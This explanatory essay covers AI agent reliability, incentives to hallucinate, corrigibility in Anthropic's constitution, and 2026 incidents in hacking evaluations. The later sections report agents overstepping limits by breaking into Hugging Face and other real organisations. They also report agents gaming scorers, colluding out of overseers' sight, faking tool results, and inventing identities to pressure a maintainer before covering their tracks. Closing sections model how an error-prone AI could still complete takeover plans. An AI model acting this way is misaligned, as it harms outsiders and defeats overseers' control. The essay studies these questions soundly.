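| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence is a guide to its success | Asked the agent to rate its confidence after each task |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | Had a language model inspect the record of each task |

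The measure of consistent outcomes shows how reliability differs from accuracy. If an agent succeeds on a task with frequency *p*, the task scores (2*p* − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. Suppose one agent always succeeds on eight tasks out of ten and always fails on the other two. Every task scores 1, so the agent is perfectly consistent. Another agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time on each of the ten, so each task scores only 0.36. Both are 80 per cent accurate, but a user can learn which two tasks not to give the first agent, while the second might fail at any of the ten on any attempt.

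Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. The 165 GAIA tasks required browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. The other set, from a test called τ-bench, simulated an airline's customer service, where agents change bookings and issue refunds. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest.

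Over those two years accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and barely visible ones on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again, even though the team had turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' output wherever it could. They tended to take similar kinds of action each time, but in a different order. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can approach a problem in more ways. Most models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when someone reworded a request.

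The overall score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, probably makes progress look slower than it was. Two-thirds of the consistency score measures whether an agent takes the same route and uses the same resources each time, which a user may not care about if the answer is right. Two-thirds of the robustness score comes from tool failures and changed formats, where most models were already near the maximum. Together these make up four-ninths of the overall score. But the central finding doesn't depend on the average, since consistency of outcomes was also low and the newest models did not reliably improve on it in both sets of tasks.

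Enough capability must eventually make an agent reliable on a fixed set of tasks, which is one objection to measuring reliability separately. An agent with an average success rate of *a* has an outcome consistency of at least (2*a* − 1)², which is 0.81 at 95 per cent accuracy and 0.96 at 99 per cent. But people give a better agent harder work, so it may spend most of its time on tasks where its success still varies. The two sets of tasks also cover only a small part of what agents do, and the team used a single software set-up for each.

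An agent's unreliability matters less when a person checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent which succeeds on 90 per cent of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a good assistant, because a person reviews its output before acting on it. The same agent would be unacceptable if it acted alone. They leave safety out of their overall score because good behaviour 99 per cent of the time could hide a catastrophe in the remaining 1 per cent. The most recent models did break far fewer rules in the airline tasks. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation.

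### Why a model learns to guess

An agent that knew when it was likely to fail could ask for help, and its remaining mistakes would do less harm. Current methods of building and testing language models often reward guessing instead. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

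Kalai and colleagues, three of them affiliated with OpenAI, explain hallucinations in two stages. In the first, a language model learns to imitate a large body of text. They prove that it will then produce false statements even if the text contains none, because a model that cannot tell true statements from plausible false ones will produce some of each. Its rate of false statements is at least roughly twice the rate at which it would misjudge whether a statement is valid. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model has to memorise each one. Kalai and Vempala had already derived a bound for such facts in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong at this stage.

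Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage this by giving one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers compete on these scores, so they have a reason to prefer models that guess.

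Suppose a model knows the answers to 70 of 100 questions and has a 20 per cent chance of guessing each of the other 30 correctly. It scores 70 if it answers "I don't know" to those 30, but its expected score is 76 if it guesses. Guessing makes the model look better, even though it also produces an average of 24 false answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model, in each question, how confident it should be before it answers. If the threshold is *t*, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points, and "I don't know" scores zero. For a threshold of 75 per cent, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25, or 3. (The paper gives 2, which does not match its formula.) A model that is 60 per cent confident can expect 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it does better to say that it doesn't know.

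| Chance the answer is right | Expected score, right-or-wrong grading | Expected score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −2.20 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Under this rule, the model that answers "I don't know" when unsure still scores 70 on the hundred questions. The guesser can expect 76 right answers and 24 wrong ones, and losing three points for each wrong answer leaves it with a score of 4. Testers can also set several confidence thresholds and check whether a model answers fewer questions as the threshold rises. Kalai and colleagues want the makers of established tests to adopt the rule, because a new hallucination test would have little influence if all the others kept rewarding guesses.

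The rule has limits. It treats all mistakes alike, although a wrong birthday matters less than a wrong drug dose. It also needs a grader that recognises wrong answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) warns that language models acting as graders often accept fluent but false answers, in which case convincing guesses score higher than they should. When an agent takes actions, a sensible confidence threshold may be very high. If people want it to delete files only when it is 99.9 per cent sure that nobody needs them, the formula sets the penalty for a mistake at 999 points.

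### How well models know when they are wrong

A penalty for wrong answers helps only if a model can roughly estimate its chance of being right. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time but puts its confidence at 90 per cent will keep answering and losing points. Two properties of these estimates matter, and a model can have one without the other. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that it succeeds at about 80 per cent of the tasks to which it assigns 80 per cent confidence. It discriminates well if it assigns higher confidence to the tasks it gets right than to those it gets wrong. An agent that succeeds at 70 per cent of its tasks and assigns 70 per cent confidence to every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help the user find the failures.

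*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* describes models as systematically overestimating how often they are right. That description is now partly out of date. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, and that Claude models did particularly well on both sets of tasks. Faulty answer keys also accounted for some of the earlier overconfidence. When the team removed the airline tasks with faulty keys, calibration improved because agents were no longer penalized for being confident in correct answers.

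Discrimination has improved less evenly. It got better in recent models on the airline tasks, but on GAIA it showed no clear improvement and was worse in some of the newest models. So a current agent may estimate well how often it fails at open-ended work but still be poor at identifying which tasks it has failed. Identifying the failed tasks is more useful to someone deciding what to check. The agents reported their confidence only after they had finished, so the study doesn't show whether they could have recognised trouble early enough to stop.

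### Teaching machines to monitor their own thinking

Some researchers think developers should train this kind of self-knowledge directly. In *Imagining and building wise machines* (2024), Johnson, Karimi and colleagues argue that AI has become smarter without becoming correspondingly wiser, and that it mainly lacks metacognition, the ability to monitor and regulate one's own thinking.

On their account, wisdom is for problems that calculation can't settle. The values at stake may have no common scale, the possible outcomes may be impossible to list, or the situation may be unlike anything the person has met before. People handle such problems with rules of thumb and with stories about what might happen. But rules of thumb conflict, so a doctor needs some way to choose between "trust your own judgement" and "trust whoever knows more". In one of the team's examples, a world-class cardiologist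 consults a much more junior colleague because the colleague knows the patient's history better. Medical knowledge alone isn't enough for her to decide to do this, because she also has to notice what she doesn't know.

Johnson and colleagues describe three functions of metacognition: seeking missing information, choosing between conflicting strategies, and checking whether a result makes sense before acting on it. They suggest several ways to build it into machines. A system could pause when its confidence falls below a set level, then reconsider or ask someone. A separate program could look for contradictions in the system's reasoning, or several systems could be required to agree before any of them takes a critical step. Developers could also train a model first to recognise when a situation calls for humility, and then to act accordingly.

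They would test such a system on new versions of the dilemmas psychologists use with people, and would score its reasoning as well as its answers. They concede that no test can replace real-world experience, so they want people to introduce these systems slowly.

A system that pauses only when its confidence is low will not pause when it is confidently wrong. KataGo stayed confident until shortly before it lost its ring of stones, so such a check would not have stopped it. The results on GAIA suggest that language models have the same problem. An independent checker could help if it doesn't share the system's blind spots.

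Training on explanations has a different weakness. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that an answer can please a human judge for the wrong reasons, and that models sometimes produce false explanations for what they did. Developers who reward humble explanations may therefore train a model to sound humble without recognizing its limits. The remedy is to compare the model's stated limits with its performance, which is easy for an airline refund and hard for a dilemma with no agreed answer.

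Johnson and colleagues also hope that wiser machines would have better aims, since people who reason wisely tend to care more about the common good. But noticing gaps in one's knowledge and checking a plan before acting would help an agent achieve almost any goal. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would make more of them if it knew when to doubt its own forecasts. Their idea of wisdom also includes balancing different people's interests, which would restrain such a machine, but that balancing has to come from the machine's goals. They list the possibility that someone could use a wise AI for malicious ends as an open question.

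### Anthropic's case for judgement and correction

In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character it wants its Claude models to have and which it uses in training them. The document compares guiding a model by clear rules with relying on its judgement. Clear rules are predictable, make violations easy to spot and are harder for a manipulator to argue away. But they fail in unforeseen situations, which is close to Kant's reason for thinking that no set of rules can replace judgement. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models must be able to apply broad principles in new situations instead of following specific rules mechanically.

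Anthropic prefers judgement to firm rules in most cases. It keeps firm rules for cases where mistakes would be very serious, where a model's judgement may not be robust enough, or where flexibility would invite manipulation. It also prefers judgement because training a model on a narrow rule can change its behaviour far more widely. If developers taught Claude always to recommend professional help when someone talks about their feelings, even when this would not help the person, Claude might learn that it is the sort of entity that puts avoiding blame first.

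Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct it, even when Claude is confident that it is right. Anthropic's reason is that training is imperfect, so a model could have mistaken beliefs or bad values without knowing it. Claude may object to an order or decline to take part, but it should not resist when the appropriate people tell it to stop.

It can be consistent to trust a model's judgement about a user's grief but not about its own correction, because mistakes about correction can be harder to fix. If Claude gives someone poor advice, people can notice and retrain it, but if it wrongly prevents them from retraining it, they may lose the means to fix anything else. Suppose that resisting correction would gain 1 point if Claude were right and lose 99 if it were wrong. Resistance would be worthwhile only if Claude were more than 99 per cent likely to be right.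 But the problem of discrimination applies to values too, since a model with subtly bad values might be just as certain as one with good values, and its own confidence cannot show which it is.

Anthropic gives further reasons for an AI agent to be cautious if it finds evidence of a huge fraud while working for a company. The agent may not know about an innocent explanation or an investigation already under way. It often can't check the evidence or consult a colleague, and someone may have planted the evidence to provoke it. Many copies of the model could make the same mistake at once. A series of plausible arguments might also lead the agent to a drastic step. Anthropic wants the agent to raise concerns or decline the work, preferably before starting, as a surgeon with doubts should refuse an operation rather than abandon it halfway.

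Claude has to judge who is entitled to correct it, because Anthropic limits the duty to accept correction to appropriate oversight through legitimate channels. A model with flawed judgement could decide that the people trying to stop it had no right to do so. If the lessons of narrow training spread, as Anthropic suggests, then teaching a model to refuse some requests on ethical grounds might also make it readier to refuse correction, and teaching it to accept correction might make it too compliant elsewhere.

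Outsiders also find it harder to hold a company to broad principles than to rules. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the legal scholar Yuval Shany nevertheless says that the constitution contributes meaningfully to transparency, because its definitions, examples and ranked priorities help people interpret what Claude does. He thinks it could have gone further.

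Publishing the aims does not show that training achieves them, and Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document. The reliability results offer some indirect evidence. Calibration and rule-following improved much more than consistency and discrimination, and Rabanser and colleagues suspect this is because developers deliberately trained for the first two. If so, at least some parts of good judgement respond to training. But the newest models from all three companies broke fewer rules, so the improvement cannot be credited to Anthropic's constitution in particular. The airline tasks also did not test the situation that matters most for correction, in which an agent is sure that it is right and that the people who want to stop it are wrong.

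## Misjudgement by capable agents in 2026

Between April and July 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations' computer systems, or tried to, while OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) were testing their hacking skills. None of the testers had asked for these attacks. The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, so investigators could compare what an agent believed with what it did. However, a model's written reasoning is not always what causes its behaviour.

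An agent that attacks the wrong target may have misread its situation, for instance by mistaking a real company for part of an exercise. It may have understood the situation but given too little weight to the harm or to its lack of permission. Or it may have competently pursued an aim it should not have had, such as the hospital agent's exclusive focus on the surgical accounts. Learning the facts would stop an agent that had only misread its situation, but not one with the wrong aim.

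### What the Hugging Face attackers believed

In early July, OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to use one specified flaw in a program to obtain a secret string. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them apart from one another and off the internet. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages, and roughly 700 of those took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data online. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which is based on six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and about 5 per cent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

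The agents' reasoning contradicts a Fortune (2026) report, published about a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, that the agents had not known they were hacking and might not even have thought of it as cheating. One agent noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Wijk and colleagues checked 10 to 30 transcripts for agents that took the attack to be an intended part of the task and found none.

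The agents were also right that many of their tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

The agents' serious mistake was about the scoring. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without using the specified flaw. But after reading the paper that describes ExploitGym, they believed that the scorer would also inspect the record of their work and fail any agent that had obtained the flag the wrong way. Hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool this check. OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

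The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find records there that would show how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer, and judged this to be the main motive of about 60. For roughly 30, the main motive seemed to be finding solutions or other agents' records, the motive OpenAI's report emphasises. The two motives were often hard to separate.

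If the agents had known the truth about the scorer, they would probably have left Hugging Face alone, but they would still have cheated by submitting flags they knew they had not earned. The false belief explains why they targeted this company, but not why they were willing to break the rules of the test.

### Scruples and score-keeping

One agent refused to join because it recognised the activity as malicious. Another decided not to reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. A third proposed to the others that they email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. One of them vetoed this as social engineering, meaning the manipulation of people to get round security, and advised getting the data from Hugging Face directly. That agent used the same name as the one that had found the first way into Hugging Face's systems.

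An agent that objected to a polite email during a break-in seems to have lacked judgement in Kant's sense. It applied its rule against manipulating people to a borderline case while the break-in, a much clearer wrong, continued. More often, ethical doubts had no effect. One agent acknowledged that the attack went beyond its task, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

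None of the agents tried to warn a person. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six in which an agent considered it. Some of those agents thought reporting was not their job, and others saw no obvious way to do it and did not look for one.

The agents could weigh risks well when their own tasks were at stake. One planned an experiment that might reveal how the scorer worked, but dropped it after estimating that the chance of spoiling its own task was perhaps more than 20 per cent and the chance that the experiment would help was less than 5 per cent. Agents rarely reasoned this carefully about the harm to Hugging Face. This suggests that they could weigh risks but gave the company's interests very little weight, which is closer to a wrong aim than to a lack of skill in weighing them.

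The agents' judgement about how to pursue their goals was also uneven. They confidently predicted when their systems would reset, and the predictions soon proved wrong. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal and went ahead when none did.

OpenAI's records of the research model's training also suggest that it had the wrong aim. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the interface had no option to set the time. The agent took control of the machine to change the time, and training rewarded that too. Cheating of this kind became more common during the training runs that contributed to the model. On most tasks, solving the task as intended also produces the result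 that scores, just as Yudkowsky's two rules gave the same answers on the training pictures. Where the two aims differed, training sometimes rewarded cheating. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

The agents were not always trying to get a high score. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks because the results would help the others. Many of these agents expected to fail anyway, but one hesitated because it still had a very large budget for further work, then gave it up when the others urged it to. OpenAI trains its models to work in teams using an official tool, and thinks they also began collaborating where nobody had authorised it because of this training.

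Of the 533 agents exchanging messages while the attack grew, more than 90 per cent joined in. They were reading and answering each other's messages, so their decisions were not independent. Failures this uniform would count as bias rather than variance only if they came from separate attempts. The 700 attackers were also at most a few per cent of the agents OpenAI had launched.

The evidence about the agents' motives comes largely from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, which did most of the analysis because Wijk and colleagues had far too much text to read. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They warn that their account of the agents' reasoning may therefore be too charitable. At least 96 transcripts contained tool results that agents had faked, but all the fakes the researchers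 found were small tests. The researchers saw no sign that agents were falsifying their reasoning.

### Real companies in a supposed simulation

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, Anthropic, 2026). The task was to find a flag in a fictional company's network. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the models had access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the contractor that supplied the tests.

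| Model | Runs | What it took its targets to be | What it did as signs appeared that they were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Part of the exercise, then real | Carried on in all four |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Possibly real, then simulated | Carried on |
| Unreleased research model | 1 | Simulated, then real | Stopped |

The research model is the clearest case of misreading. It believed its actions were harmless and stopped on its own when it worked out that they were not, although Anthropic would have liked it to stop sooner.

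Opus 4.7's behaviour is harder to excuse, because it identified the system as real in every run. Anthropic says it continued because it assumed the real company must be part of the exercise, but reports that reasoning in only two of the four runs. In the other two, it either weighed the matter badly or did not treat the fact that the company was real as a reason to stop.

Mythos 5 published malicious software where anyone could download it, and 15 real systems ran it. Early on it had reasoned that if the internet was real, this would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that the internet was fake, partly because it did not recognise the organisations that vouched for the security of its connections, though they were genuine, and partly because the date was 2026. People use a model some time after its training data ends, so an unexpectedly late date is poor evidence of a hoax. When real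 security scanners ran the software, Mythos 5 took them for scripted characters.

By Mythos 5's own account, its action would have been wrong if the internet was real. Even if it was 95 per cent sure of being in a simulation, a one-in-twenty chance of attacking strangers is a large risk to take to win an exercise. So Mythos 5 misread its situation and was also much too sure of its reading. Anthropic thinks its conduct fell short whatever it believed, because a person who had to go to such lengths to publish the software would probably have realised that this was no longer a simulation.

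The mistake also allowed the model to finish the task. If training had made Mythos 5 value finishing too highly, it may have too quickly accepted a conclusion that suited it, as Kahan thought partisans do. Its false belief would then have come partly from a wrong aim. One run is not enough to establish this. Researchers would need many runs, some with realistic simulations and some with evidence of a live connection, to see whether the model mistakes real systems for fake ones more often than the reverse.

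Anthropic saw no evidence that any of the models had a goal of its own, and regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is plausible for the research model, which was misled by the false prompt and corrected its mistake when it saw the facts, but less convincing for the other two models. Anthropic was also judging its own products, though it was discussing an outside review with METR when it published its account.

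### Deception in the AISI runs

AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access. Its researchers ran two hacking challenges 122 times with seven models, and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous hacking requests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

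About 21 per cent of Mythos 5's 43 runs and 3 per cent of Sol's 35 included such an action. The comparison is weaker than it looks because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's volunteer maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer refused to approve the code. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier (2026) calls such conduct "genie behavior". The agent was trying to deliver what the testers had asked for,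 but by means they would never have accepted, like a genie that grants a wish disastrously.

In some runs, agents misbehaved because errors in the prompt had led them to believe, wrongly, that no solution existed within the limits of the task. But in other runs they misbehaved even though they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had assumed that models with safety training would not need to be told.

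AISI cannot say how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. The agent that covered its tracks may have known, but it might also have thought it was in an exercise and deceiving fictional characters. To tell which, investigators would have to find out whether the agent believed the maintainer was a real person when it invented the false identities.

### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

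AISI has also tested another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, in a simulation with simulated maintainers of open-source software. Astra attempted supply-chain attacks against them, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. This means it tried to get malicious code into software that other people rely on, as the agent with the invented identities had done.

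Testing whether misconduct grows with capability requires comparing how often models attempt such attacks rather than how often they complete them, because completion depends on skill as well as willingness. Suppose an older and a newer model both attempt an attack in 30 per cent of runs, but the older one succeeds in 20 per cent of its attempts and the newer one in 90 per cent. The older model would complete attacks in 6 per cent of runs and the newer one in 27 per cent, making the newer model more dangerous even though it is no more inclined to overstep.

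In a different simulation, Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Socket reports 34 flags for serious misconduct by Astra in 54,218 tasks, or about one in 1,600, compared with 73 for Sol. But Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol did. In Anthropic's incidents, only the newest of its three models stopped. This also seems to suggest improvement, but each model faced a different scenario, and Anthropic warns against inferring a trend.

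Testing a model without the usual filters is a reasonable way to find out what it might do if they failed, but it cannot show how often the model would cause harm in ordinary use. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI tested how often a model would compromise computer systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and software set-up that customers get. If the set-up can matter that much, how two models rank in one set-up is weak evidence of how they would rank in another. To establish a trend, researchers would have to test several generations of models in the same varied scenarios, with and without safeguards.

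### Telling poor judgement from wrong aims

The incidents of 2026 support two broad readings. The first is that these are capable systems with poor judgement, which get carried away by a hard task, trust flimsy evidence and fail to stop and ask. The second is that training has given them an aim, such as getting a passing result by any available means, and they pursue it well. The readings can overlap, since a model that puts far too much value on finishing has both a distorted sense of proportion and an aim its developers did not intend. They still lead to different expectations, because better information and clearer limits should help a system with poor judgement a lot, whereas a system with the wrong aim would use better information to pursue that aim.

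OpenAI's hundredfold reduction seems to favour the first reading, because a model that behaves well when given suitable instructions is not determined to misbehave. Yet ExploitGym's instructions plainly stated which flaw the agents had to use, and the agents went to great trouble to get round them. A model that cares mainly about its score might also follow instructions more closely when it expects a reward for doing so.

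A better test would repeat one of the incidents in a sealed simulation and change one thing at a time. Researchers could first give the agent convincing evidence that its target is real. If it had only misread the situation, it should stop. If it continues, they could gradually increase the harm to outsiders. An agent that weighs this harm badly should stop eventually, though later than a sensible person would. One that gives outsiders no weight should continue however bad the harm becomes, unless the harm interferes with its aim.

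An obvious weakness of such a test is that the agent may realise the evidence is fake. It might then carry on because it correctly reasons that nobody will get hurt, or stop because it suspects that researchers are watching. Its written reasoning would help to distinguish these cases if it included these suspicions, but a system trying to hide its aim might leave them out.

Training records avoid some of this difficulty because they show what developers rewarded before the incident. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The terms of Wijk and colleagues' investigation excluded both questions, but OpenAI's report partly answers the first.

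## How proneness to error changes the danger

A system can be both error-prone and dangerous. The agents that attacked Hugging Face misjudged how the test scored their work and when their systems would reset, yet they still got into the company's computers. A system with a goal that people oppose has to be good enough to get past them, which is a much lower standard than never making a mistake. A system's mistakes can also do harm, whatever its goal is.

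### Good enough to win

The case that poor judgement is compatible with the danger of a pursued goal has three premises:

1. A system with an unwanted goal is dangerous if it is competent enough to overcome the people and safeguards in its way.
2. A system can be that competent and still make serious mistakes.
3. A system of that kind could have an unwanted goal.

Under Premise 1, the danger depends on the opposition as well as on the system. An error-prone system could succeed against weak opposition but fail against strong opposition. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that the opposition is stronger than it looks, because markets, societies and ecosystems would all react to whatever a superintelligence did. The review also argues that no shortcut exists for accurately predicting some complex systems, so a superintelligence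 would face the same uncertainties as human planners.

The difficulty of predicting events is a good reason to doubt stories in which a machine foresees everything. But human planners have conquered continents under the same uncertainty, and the people trying to stop the machine would face it too. A machine with a modest aim, such as stealing money or copying itself to another computer, would also have much less to predict. So unpredictability means that a system must be more competent to succeed, but it doesn't have to be perfect.

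In a debate with Pinker published by the Future of Life Institute, the computer scientist Stuart Russell made a useful comparison for premise 2. Chimpanzees can beat people at memorising strings of digits, but this doesn't help them much against us. People also often misjudge things and still dominate every other large animal.

KataGo's blind spot decided games only once an opponent could practise against a fixed copy of it. AI developers can practise against their own models in the same way before anything goes wrong, so people may have an advantage if developers do this.

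*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, challenges premise 2 in a different way. It discusses agents that learn to maximise a single score over a long period, like a boat-racing program that circled forever to hit the same targets and never finished the race. Narayanan and Kapoor think such agents will be more ineffective than dangerous in the open-ended real world. But the agents of 2026, which had also learned some bad habits from reward, were effective enough to break into real companies. They were still nowhere near able to defeat a society that was trying to stop them.

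Premise 3 requires only the weak orthogonality thesis and some way for training to produce the wrong goal. The system has to keep to that goal only for as long as its plan takes, which even a system as erratic as those in the hot mess experiments might still manage.

All this shows that the combination is possible, and says nothing about how likely a blundering system is to get its way.

### Long plans and second chances

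The arithmetic that LeCun applied to long answers also applies to long plans. Suppose a plan has 50 independent steps, all of which must succeed. A system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has a 60.5 per cent chance of completing the plan. At 95 per cent per step, the chance falls to 7.7 per cent.

If the system can retry each failed step once, and each attempt is 95 per cent reliable, the chance of failing a step twice in a row is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent. Each step then succeeds 99.75 per cent of the time, and the whole plan succeeds 88 per cent of the time. The system makes as many first mistakes as before, but it recovers from nearly all of them.

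| Success at each try | Second try? | What else happens | Chance the plan works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | No | | 60.5% |
| 95% | No | | 7.7% |
| 95% | Yes | | 88% |
| 95% | Yes | People notice 1 in 10 first failures and stop the system | 70% |
| 95% | Yes | People notice half of first failures and stop the system | 26% |
| 95% | Yes | Half of failures come from a misconception that spoils the second try too | 27% |

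The system is equally error-prone in the last five rows, yet its chances range from 7.7 to 88 per cent, depending on whether it can recover, whether anyone is watching, and whether it learns from a failure or repeats it. A count of a system's mistakes is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

If mistakes aren't independent, long plans can be harder or easier to complete. Repeated misconceptions make second tries less useful, as the last row shows. But if mistakes cluster in bad runs, long plans become easier. A system that did everything right in 95 per cent of runs and everything wrong in the rest would also average 95 per cent per step, and it would complete the plan 95 per cent of the time without any second tries. Real plans are also more flexible than this one, since a system that can't get past one obstacle may find a way round it. But the later steps of a plan to take power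 would presumably be harder than the early ones, because more people would be resisting by then.

Several copies of a system can also try the same plan. If 30 copies each have a 7.7 per cent chance and their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 91 per cent. This assumes that the failed attempts don't alert anybody. That may be reasonable for a plan to guess a password, but not for a plan to disable a country's army.

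### Accidents grow with use

Recovery from errors makes less difference to accidents. Suppose a system makes a harmful slip that nobody can undo, such as wiping the only copy of a hospital's records, once in every 10,000 actions on average. The chance of at least one such slip in 10,000 actions is 1 − 0.9999<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 63 per cent. In 100,000 actions, at least one is practically certain. Such an accident can happen without the system having any goal of its own. The national grid blackout that Müller and Cannon imagine would be an example.

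The number of accidents depends on how much people use a system as well as on its error rate. If a system becomes ten times more reliable and people then use it a hundred times as much, accidents should increase tenfold. To keep the chance of any error in 10,000 actions below 1 per cent, the error rate has to fall to about one per million actions.

Slips may not be independent either. Suppose the system takes 10,000 actions in each of 100 hospitals, and slips only in a rare situation that arises in one of them, where it slips 100 times. The average rate is still one in 10,000, but 99 hospitals have no slips and the other has a disaster. Copies of one model share their flaws, so this pattern is more worrying for AI than for a staff of nurses who each make different mistakes.

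Better reliability therefore has opposite effects on the two dangers. It makes each action less likely to cause an accident, but it also makes a system better at completing long plans, including plans that people don't want.

### Whether a foolish system would fail its tests

A common reply is that people would find out that a system was foolish long before they gave it any power. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a robot asked to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it. Organisations let a technology make important decisions only after it has worked well where less was at stake. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that any system without common sense "would fail these earlier tests".

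Narayanan and Kapoor point to self-driving cars, where they think safety contributed to commercial success. Waymo expanded cautiously and has the best safety record. Cruise was more aggressive, had worse outcomes and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell off its self-driving unit. Pinker notes that deaths from accidents at work, at home and in transport have fallen by more than 95 per cent since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. Governments and engineers achieved this by studying accident statistics and changing their rules and designs.

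These examples support the argument where accidents are frequent, visible and survivable. Accident statistics exist only because people had the accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves contrast cars with social media, where it is very hard to show that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm. Researchers still disagree about such harms, and companies and regulators have done much less about them than about car accidents. A system that makes foolish decisions will be withdrawn if they cause obvious harm such as car crashes, but it may stay in use if they only make society slightly worse.

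Russell objects that tests miss faults. Intel tested its Pentium chip on billions of calculations and still sold it with a fault that gave some wrong answers. (Russell speaks of multiplication, but the well-known Pentium fault was in division.) Intel estimated that the fault would affect about one in 9 billion random divisions. At that rate, a billion random tests would have an 89 per cent chance of missing it.

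### What a thousand clean tests leave open

Statisticians have a rough rule for this situation, the rule of three. If a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95 per cent confidence. The rule comes from asking how high the rate *p* could be before a clean record became a one-in-twenty event:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

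For 1,000 tests, this gives an upper limit of *p* = 0.3 per cent, though the true rate may be zero. A developer needs about 30,000 clean tests to rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000, and about 3 million to rule out one in a million.

| True rate of harmful failure | Chance of passing 1,000 tests | Failures expected in a million actions |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Practically none | 50,000 |
| 1% | 0.004% | 10,000 |
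| 0.3% | 5% | 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 37% | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 90% | 100 |

Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the first two rows. A robot that robs shops whenever it is in a hurry would not pass testing. The systems that do pass rarely fail, and people then use them on a far larger scale than anyone tested.

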